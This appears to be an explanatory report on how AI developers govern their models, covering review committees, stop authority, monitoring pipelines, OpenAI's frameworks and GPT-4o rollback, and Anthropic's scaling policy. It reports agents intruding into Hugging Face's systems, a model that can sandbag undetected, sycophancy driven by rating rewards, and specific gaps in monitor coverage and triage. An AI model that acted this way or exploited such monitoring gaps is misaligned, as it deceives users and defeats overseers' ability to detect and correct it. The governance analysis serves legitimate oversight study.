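# Internal review, intervention authority and monitoring in AI developers

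## What the three functions are and how they fit together

Companies that develop advanced AI models have people and procedures for judging whether a model is safe enough to release, for stopping it if it turns out to be unsafe, and for noticing problems early. Much depends on these arrangements because outsiders have little direct power over the decisions. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, concluded that in most AI laboratories an outsider can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

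An internal review body is a company committee or council that examines a model's risks and advises or decides on its development, release or internal use. Intervention authority is the recognised power to delay, restrict, roll back, quarantine or shut down a model or a training run. Early-warning monitoring covers the tests, automatic classifiers, logs and reports meant to reveal a danger before it causes serious harm. Developers usually describe parts of all three in a safety framework, a written policy on how they assess and respond to severe risks.

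A review before release cannot catch every danger. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave two reasons why a danger may appear only later: pre-release tests miss some risks, and people find ways to get more out of a model already in service, for example by connecting it to new tools. So somebody has to keep monitoring the model after release, and somebody needs the power to act on any danger found, along with a switch that works. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the switch technical control, and the authority, information, independence and time to use it institutional control; a company can have either without the other.

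The need is greatest in internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, found that this use appeared to be ungoverned. Internal use has since grown very large. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) doing research and engineering at any one time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). People still made the important decisions about whether to proceed or stop, but they saw only a tiny part of what the agents did.

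### From a signal to an outside report

Suppose a company assigns an agent to fix a fault in its software, and the agent starts searching for passwords that nobody gave it. Seven things have to happen for the company to make full use of this warning, and the process can fail at any of them.

**Signal.** A monitor has to read the agent's activity and flag it, but it may not be running, even when the developer reports high coverage of other kinds of activity. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that OpenAI reported leaving less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic unmonitored. Yet its monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

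In **triage**, a person or program separates real incidents from false alarms and ranks them by severity. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, after automated filtering and AI summaries. Triage therefore depends heavily on whether the filters pick the right 50, and Anthropic has said that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages.

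**Escalation** must bring the case to someone senior enough to act. O'Brien and colleagues sketch a route from an analyst to the head of a security operations centre, then to the chief information security officer. A warning can stall because the people who see it do not understand what it means. OpenAI engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

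**Decision.** When this function fails, it is usually because the decision comes too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a generic AI developer. It describes a stop command that comes after the harmful output, either because the approval procedure is slow or because the relevant information sat in a queue. The analysis is based on public documents, so these are failures that the structure permits, not failures observed at any company.

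**Action.** Staff then revoke the agent's access or switch the agent off. Carlucci and colleagues say that monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI read logs only after a session ends. If so, the agent's code may already be part of the company's software by the time staff act.

**Record.** Investigators need a record of the agent's actions and any changes to its permissions. They also need to know which safeguards applied, who approved what and who was told (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Technical logs can be incomplete. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a company should record objections before it acts on a decision. Objections recorded afterwards may never have had a chance to change the decision.

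**Outside report.** Whether a regulator hears of the case depends largely on legal definitions. If an agent found the passwords but did not use them, that would be a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely use them in detection.

### The forms of intervention

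Most interventions are much less drastic than switching a model off. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs, removing features and forbidding certain uses, with withdrawal and shutdown as the most drastic measures. They assume that the developer controls access to the model.

That assumption is weaker for models used inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal models often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones, change continuously instead of in numbered releases, and may call on other AI systems. Internal models also produce no customer complaints or findings from outside researchers. The assumption fails altogether once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then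 run a copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

| Intervention | What the company does | Difficulty with internal use | Difficulty with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Holds back a launch until tests or safeguards are ready | Staff and agents may already be using the model | Possible only before publication |
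| Restricting access | Limits users, requests, features or uses | Useful work often requires broad permissions, and some staff can change the settings | Anyone with a copy can remove the limits |
| Rollback | Replaces the model with an earlier version | Continuous changes may leave no clear version to return to, and code the model wrote stays in place | Users can keep the version they have |
| Quarantining a model | Cuts it off from networks, credentials and other systems while keeping it for study | Links to other systems make it hard to say where the model ends | Copies run on machines outside the company's reach |
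| Halting a training run | Stops training before it is complete | Agents may themselves have permission to launch runs | Others can continue training from the published weights |
| Full shutdown | Withdraws the model, cuts its power or destroys it | The company's own research may depend on it | Other people's copies keep running |

The stronger measures become more disruptive as people and products come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues note that few products had time to become reliant on either. Shutting down a model that hospitals or emergency services use could endanger people, so they recommend agreeing beforehand on a fallback, which could be an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators.

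Who may trigger a stop matters as much as the range of measures. Any worker on a Toyota production line can halt it by pulling the "andon cord". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes something similar for training runs. Junior technical staff, who may be the first to learn of a threat, could order a short pause, and extending it would require the agreement of increasingly senior people. A pause could then start quickly but would get more deliberation as it became more disruptive. For harms that unfold faster than a person can react, such as theft of a model's weights, O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers, with manual ones for cases that nobody foresaw. Developers do sometimes halt training, as when Anthropic temporarily paused some of its own, which Kahn (2026) reported at the start of September.

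### Advice, decision and oversight

A committee's title is a poor guide to its power. An advisory body reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, which an executive may reject. A deciding executive, such as a chief executive or a designated safety officer, can approve or stop a release. A board of directors, or a committee of the board, can overrule that executive if the company's rules give it the power, and can usually replace the chief executive as well. But directors work part-time and get most of their information from the managers they oversee, so even a board with full legal authority may learn of a dangerous model too late to act.

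Published documents are often vague about the power to stop development or deployment. Carlucci and colleagues examined safety frameworks, related company reports and legislation, and found a named authority for expanding a deployment but no named person or team responsible for pausing or restricting a model. Companies may have such people without saying so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a related gap in one developer's framework. The developer promised to pause development "when necessary" and mentioned rollback and withdrawal from the market, but did not specify what would trigger a pause or how it would carry one out.

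Other industries have a standard way to divide this work. The Three Lines Model, which spread through banking after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, assigns responsibility for risk to three groups. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out what it would mean for an AI company. The use of coding agents can illustrate it:

- **The first line runs the risk.** The engineers who use the agents decide which files and networks each may reach, and their managers answer for the result.
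- **The second line oversees it.** A risk or compliance team helps write the rules on which agent activity needs monitoring, and challenges the engineers when they ask for exceptions.
- **The third line checks both.** Internal audit, an in-house function independent of the teams it examines, takes a sample of agent sessions, finds out whether the monitors covered them and whether flags reached a person, and reports to the board.

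Internal audit reports directly to the board, which makes the directors less dependent on management. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that auditors examine three areas: the model and the tests run on it; the systems around it, such as logging and incident response; and the governance, including release decisions and the power to override them. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because models and the methods for defeating their safeguards keep changing.

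In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that the second line often sees only what the first chooses to show it, and that putting several people in charge leaves nobody really responsible. People also disagree about whether AI developers should adopt the third line. The model is still useful for showing who should check whom, even in a company that doesn't know about it.

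### Four kinds of monitoring

Tests against capability thresholds measure what a model *can* do. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards or further review under a safety framework. Companies run these tests before release and may repeat them as a model changes. However, a model may not show its full ability when tested. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted to, could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected by monitors built to catch this.

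Monitoring customers' use means checking what people do with a released model. Fast classifiers screen requests and answers as they pass, and slower, more thorough ones examine whatever the fast ones flag. Developers also periodically review stored logs for patterns that no single conversation would show. Complaints from users and investigations by journalists can help them find problems too.

The company's own AI agents need separate monitoring, because their access to its code, computing power and unreleased models lets them do damage that a customer could not. Charnock and colleagues divide the problem into coverage, accuracy, and escalation and review. Accuracy depends partly on what information the monitor has. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that letting monitors read an agent's reasoning raised the average share of bad behaviour they caught from 52%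 to 80%. This improvement would shrink if models learned to hide their reasoning or stopped writing it down.

Staff reports catch some problems that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services, 38.3% of which were reported by people rather than automated monitors. An employee may also notice that a manager has approved an exception without proper scrutiny, which no classifier is designed to detect. Staff need a safe way to report such concerns, including unconfirmed ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that companies' reports on internal use include any concerning behaviour by a model, even if nobody has confirmed a problem. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers because it does not answer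 to senior management.

### Six questions for any company

A description of committees and monitors does not establish that they would work under pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for an identifiable decision owner, a date when the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested, or an admission that it has done neither. With that standard in mind, an outsider can put six questions to any developer:

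1. Who reviews the model, and do they depend on the team that wants to release it?
2. Who makes the decision, and who can overrule it?
3. Who can stop a model or a training run, and how fast?
4. What signals reach those people, and what gets filtered out on the way?
5. What does the company record, including objections and the reasons for rejecting them?
6. Who outside the company sees the record, and when?

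## OpenAI's advisory group, board committee and the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI divides decisions about dangerous models among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. Company leadership (the chief executive or someone they designate) then decides. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, oversees those decisions and can delay a release. OpenAI has published the rules for all three bodies but much less about how they have used their powers.

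### Who reviews, who decides and who can reverse

The main rules are in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. It covers only severe harms, which OpenAI defines as those that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself).

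Each kind has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. It must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical threshold creates a danger with no precedent, and it needs safeguards during development too.

Review begins when a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold and existing safeguards do not already cover the risk. OpenAI gives four examples:

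- a frontier model (one of the company's most capable) that it plans to release;
- an agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only staff will use it;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers train it further;
- a small update, or a smaller model trained from a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

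The advisory group settles unclear cases. OpenAI can also choose a point during training for review if it expects a model to pose a severe risk before release.

Suppose a new model might help novices make a known pathogen. Staff first run automated tests and send the results to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or an assessment by outside experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, stronger safeguards or a more limited release, or ask for more testing.

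The group also considers what competitors have released. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. Before doing so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

| Body | Members | Who appoints them | Powers | Limits |
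|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, on renewable one-year terms | Company leadership, which also picks the chair | Judges capabilities and safeguards, and recommends a decision | Leadership can reject its advice or decide without it |
| Company leadership | The chief executive or a designated person | The board appoints the chief executive | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk | The board can reverse the decision |
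| Safety and Security Committee | Four board members as of November 2025 | The board | Reviews decisions, demands reports and can delay or halt a release | Its members work part-time |

The advisory group's chair makes the final decision on what the group recommends. OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning delay a decision by withholding its advice. In an emergency, the group can fast-track its review of a report while its chair works with leadership on an immediate response, but the framework sets no time limit for this.

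OpenAI also promises to keep records of the reports that reach the group and of its decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, unless the information is highly sensitive. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for going ahead. It does not specifically promise to record why leadership rejected a recommendation, which is what an investigator would most want to know after a bad release.

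### From Altman's dismissal to the attorneys general

The present arrangement took shape after the board tried to use its greatest power, removing the chief executive, and failed. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him but could not sustain the decision against staff opposition.

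A month later, OpenAI (2023) issued a trial version of the Preparedness Framework, which created the Safety Advisory Group. A separate Preparedness team would do the testing and forecasting and report to the group. Under the trial version, OpenAI could deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or below.

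The board committee followed in May 2024. At first it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its members. OpenAI also put five of its own technical and policy leaders on the committee, so it included several people whose work it was supposed to examine (OpenAI, 2024).

In September 2024, after a 90-day review, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an independent committee without Altman. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and the only director involved in the 2023 dismissal who had stayed on; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee would be briefed on major models and, together with the full board, could delay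 a release until safety concerns were addressed. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the power to delay as the committee's own.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for a set of commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers who had criticised the restructuring, goes through them one by one. Several concern the committee:

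- It belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees safety and security at the company.
- It can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a model's release.
- It has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but may observe all meetings of the company's board.

When the company's own directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

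O'Brien (2025) reported in an Associated Press interview, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Those powers had rested on the board's own policy. They are now more secure because OpenAI has also promised two state governments that it will keep the committee and its power to halt releases.

Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract for the approval right or explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter. The nonprofit and company boards also overlap almost completely. Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director within a year of the restructuring, but OpenAI had not named one by September 2026. A committee member who also sits on the company's board may have to delay a product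 that board wants to succeed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has explained one bad launch decision in some detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with them too readily, and could validate their doubts, feed their anger or encourage them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short account of what happened on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

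The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase. Users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

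Before launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

- **Offline tests**, which staff run on prepared material before release, generally looked good.
- **User trials** also looked good. In these A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
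- **Expert testers**, who talk to a model and judge its behaviour for themselves, were less happy. Some felt that it was slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly identified sycophancy.

No test in the launch process for the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a vague warning from experienced people. It launched the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

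The rollback then went quickly:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff watched usage and feedback while users shared examples of the flattery online. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation |
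| Monday 28 April | It began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | It published its first account |
| Friday 2 May | It published its second account |

OpenAI still had the earlier version to return to, and the new instructions reduced the problem while the rollback was under way. About four days passed between the first users receiving the update and the start of the rollback, so OpenAI took longer to recognise the problem than to roll the update back. The more serious failure came before launch, when OpenAI gave the testers' warning less weight than the quantitative results.

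In response, OpenAI promised to change its launch review so that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality, would be grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. The company also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try models before general release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to be more open about such changes and their known limitations.

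These promises address the mistake directly, but OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's concern must be to stop a launch, or who would decide. The threshold matters because testers often have small reservations about a model, and a company that blocked a launch over each one would release very little.

The episode also provides little evidence about the Safety Advisory Group, because a change to a chatbot's personality would not normally come near the framework's thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. The 2023 trial framework had tracked persuasion as a danger, but OpenAI dropped that category on 15 April 2025, ten days before it completed the GPT-4o release. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through other policies.

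The board committee has a broader remit. Kolter told O'Brien that it considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including effects on people's mental health. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes any role the committee played in the launch or the rollback.

### The 2026 governance framework and its incident plan

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control as risk categories. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address the danger better than testing beforehand.

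That makes the company's response to incidents more important. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it summarises in the framework. The process has five steps:

1. **Detection.** A report can come from an automated monitor, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. OpenAI also reviews activity on and off its own services.
2. **Triage.** Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, then notify the appropriate teams inside the company.
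3. **Investigation.** A response team works out the root cause, how far the problem extends and what effects it has had.
4. **Containment and repair.** The team acts to limit the harm if necessary. Once the investigation is over, OpenAI makes longer-term fixes and may hold a review of the lessons.
5. **External reporting.** Staff check whether a law or voluntary commitment calls for a report. If it does, they gather the relevant information and send it to the authorities by the deadline.

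Complaints like those about GPT-4o would fit easily into the first step. The response after that would depend on how OpenAI defines an AI safety incident and ranks its severity, which the public summary does not explain. The summary gives the order of the steps but no internal deadlines, so readers cannot tell how long a serious case might take. It also does not name anyone with the authority to order a model switched off.

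OpenAI added a voluntary disclosure procedure in September 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case of model misbehaviour, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI says it will disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, can take longer, and legal or security obligations may delay the details. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, though the procedure provides no appeal to the board committee.

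The Frontier Governance Framework also has rules for keeping risk assessments up to date. For each model it covers, OpenAI prepares a Model Report, which documents the results of its risk assessment and the safeguards in place. If the model is subject to the EU AI Act, the company must reassess the risks and update the report as appropriate when it has reasonable grounds to think that its original case for accepting them no longer holds. OpenAI gives three examples of possible triggers:

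- further training materially changes what the model can do;
- new uses of the model, or new connections to OpenAI's systems, materially increase the risk;
- a serious incident occurs.

For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is needed. It considers one unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. A company that releases models often could use this last exception repeatedly, even though many customers may still use the older model.

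In the EU, the subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for these duties, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk there. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for updating the framework, and material changes go to the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". The framework does not specify whether the Irish directors can stop a release in Europe, or what would happen if they disagreed with leadership in the United States, so their role could be a real check or mainly a legal formality.

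Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework lacks the earlier promise to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold, and it does not give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. It also says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside expertise, and it applies mainly to models released outside the company.

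When OpenAI (2026) announced its governance framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The critics are concerned about enforcement. Breaking the governance framework can bring penalties under California law, but the stricter promises are in the Preparedness Framework, which makes them easier for the company to change or ignore.

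### How independent is the check on executives?

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, decides each year whether to keep them, and can reject their recommendations. A member who objected often might not be reappointed, and nobody would have to explain why. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but members could reasonably worry about it.

One argument for this arrangement is that senior staff know the models and can get answers quickly. Another is that making one executive responsible for the decision leaves less doubt about who is to blame if it goes wrong. OpenAI says that one-year terms let it bring in fresh perspectives while keeping experienced members. The main safeguard against a bad decision by leadership is the board's power to reverse it. This works only if the board committee learns of the problem in time and is willing to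 intervene.

The committee has used its power to delay models. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever halted a release or required changes, citing confidentiality. In May 2026 he testified in the trial of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had formally requested delays twice. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also ended up delaying a model. He said there had been no pushback.

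The committee is publicly known to have delayed models, but not to have permanently blocked one. Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so it is harder to tell what it would do in a serious conflict with management. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked them for a major sacrifice.

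Its resources are another concern. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. When asked at the same trial whether the nonprofit had staff doing AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Four part-time directors would struggle to question a large technical organisation without their own staff to examine the evidence, though they would not need a research laboratory. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about earlier failures to contain AI agents before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

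The expert work below the advisory group has changed too. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that research leaders for each area of risk reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both sides agree that senior staff in different areas are responsible for biological and cyber risks, but they disagree about whether a distinct team still looks at catastrophic risk as a whole.

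Astra, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, has been the largest test of the Preparedness Framework so far. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, which it now considered sufficient for release.

OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level, and that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate standards for such a model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way, but OpenAI had not published a revised version when it made its announcement about Astra two weeks later. Not For Private Gain therefore argue that OpenAI was improvising safeguards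 that it should have written down in advance.

OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted the largest on 28 August under stricter security requirements. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the delays, leadership ordered them on its own initiative, or the board committee intervened.

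Later that month OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this method, a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards. OpenAI was working on a framework to put the proposal into practice. Such a rule would require review while a dangerous model is still being trained, well before anyone proposes to release it.

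## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, trust and Risk Reports

Anthropic already has to write a structured safety argument for its models, which it calls a Risk Report, every few months instead of before each training run. The chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the argument is good enough for the company to go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with the power to appoint directors, normally hear of the decision afterwards.

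Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the rules and took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The policy is voluntary and covers only the most serious harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents.

### How a Risk Report leads to a decision

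Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all released models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than earlier models. It always covers internal models that do large-scale research with full autonomy. The report describes the situation as of a fixed date, no more than 30 days before publication.

The policy covers four dangers. People with basic technical training might use a model to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and well-funded teams might use one to develop new kinds. A model that people trust with important work might sabotage that work. AI might also speed up research, starting with AI research, so much that the other dangers arrive very quickly. For each danger, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also explain why the benefits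 of its models justify the risks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes its case on sabotage in eight linked claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe and pervasive misalignment (goals or behaviour its developers did not intend) is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes a review of the argument written by Claude, Anthropic's own model, and discloses failures in the company's monitoring and testing.

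A report goes through four steps:

1. **Drafting.** Anthropic's experts on each danger assess the risks and write the report.
2. **Criticism.** Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. **Decision.** The chief executive and the officer read the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans to develop or deploy models can go ahead.
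4. **Notification.** They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust, so directors and trustees can see what the staff objected to.

The exception applies when Anthropic relies on a comparison with competitors. For example, it might conclude that models like its own, across the industry, create a high risk of biological attacks, but still want to keep selling its model, arguing that rivals sell equally capable ones and withdrawing it would hardly reduce the danger. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison affected the decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

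OpenAI's similar exception for competitors lets leadership make the decision itself. Anthropic's rule is stricter because it moves the decision to people outside management. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether the comparison played a "major" role. The officer decides how to interpret the policy, so an executive who wanted to avoid a vote might be able to present competitors as a secondary consideration.

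Risk Reports also come too rarely to serve as launch reviews. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff could therefore use such a model for a month or more before anyone outside the company knew about the risks. The next Risk Report must discuss whether the decisions about these internal deployments still seem reasonable.

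### What the officer does

The Responsible Scaling Officer has six main duties:

- proposing changes to the policy;
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the risk assessments;
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy;
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
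- receiving and dealing with reports of possible breaches;
- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy in unclear cases.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish in 2024, according to the website AI Productivity. Both are co-founders. A founder has the standing to refuse a launch that other executives want, while a compliance manager might not. But founders also have strong reasons to want the company to succeed. Because the officer also makes decisions under the policy and judges whether they comply with it, someone else needs to be able to check the officer.

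### What the trust can and cannot do

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as a Delaware purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal rather than enrich particular people. Anthropic established it in 2023 to help ensure that the company develops AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that have almost no investment value but carry the right to appoint directors. According to Longterm Wiki, this right was to grow in stages to a majority of the board within four years.

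Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust also receives every Risk Report and must approve those that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors. The board must consult the trust before changing the policy. On 29 April 2026, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also required Anthropic to brief the trust regularly.

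The trust cannot halt a training run, withdraw a model or reject an ordinary Risk Report, and the board can change the policy against its advice. If the trustees lost confidence in management, their main recourse would be to appoint directors willing to intervene. That could take months, and the new directors' intervention might be reversed, as the OpenAI board's was in 2023.

The trust has been slow to use its new power over reviews. Commenting on the August report, thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested an outside review and urged it to do so next time. The trust is also not fully independent of the company. Anthropic announced that Tino Cuéllar, a trustee since January 2026, had left the trust to join the company. The trust will choose his successor, so management did not gain control of the seat. But trustees who hope to work at Anthropic later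 have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even if they own no shares. There is no evidence that this influenced Cuéllar.

### Outside review and the threshold for automated research

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the capability threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. Reviewers see an almost complete version, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

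Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress rises to twice its normal rate, or Anthropic expects it to. This second route requires that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase and that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

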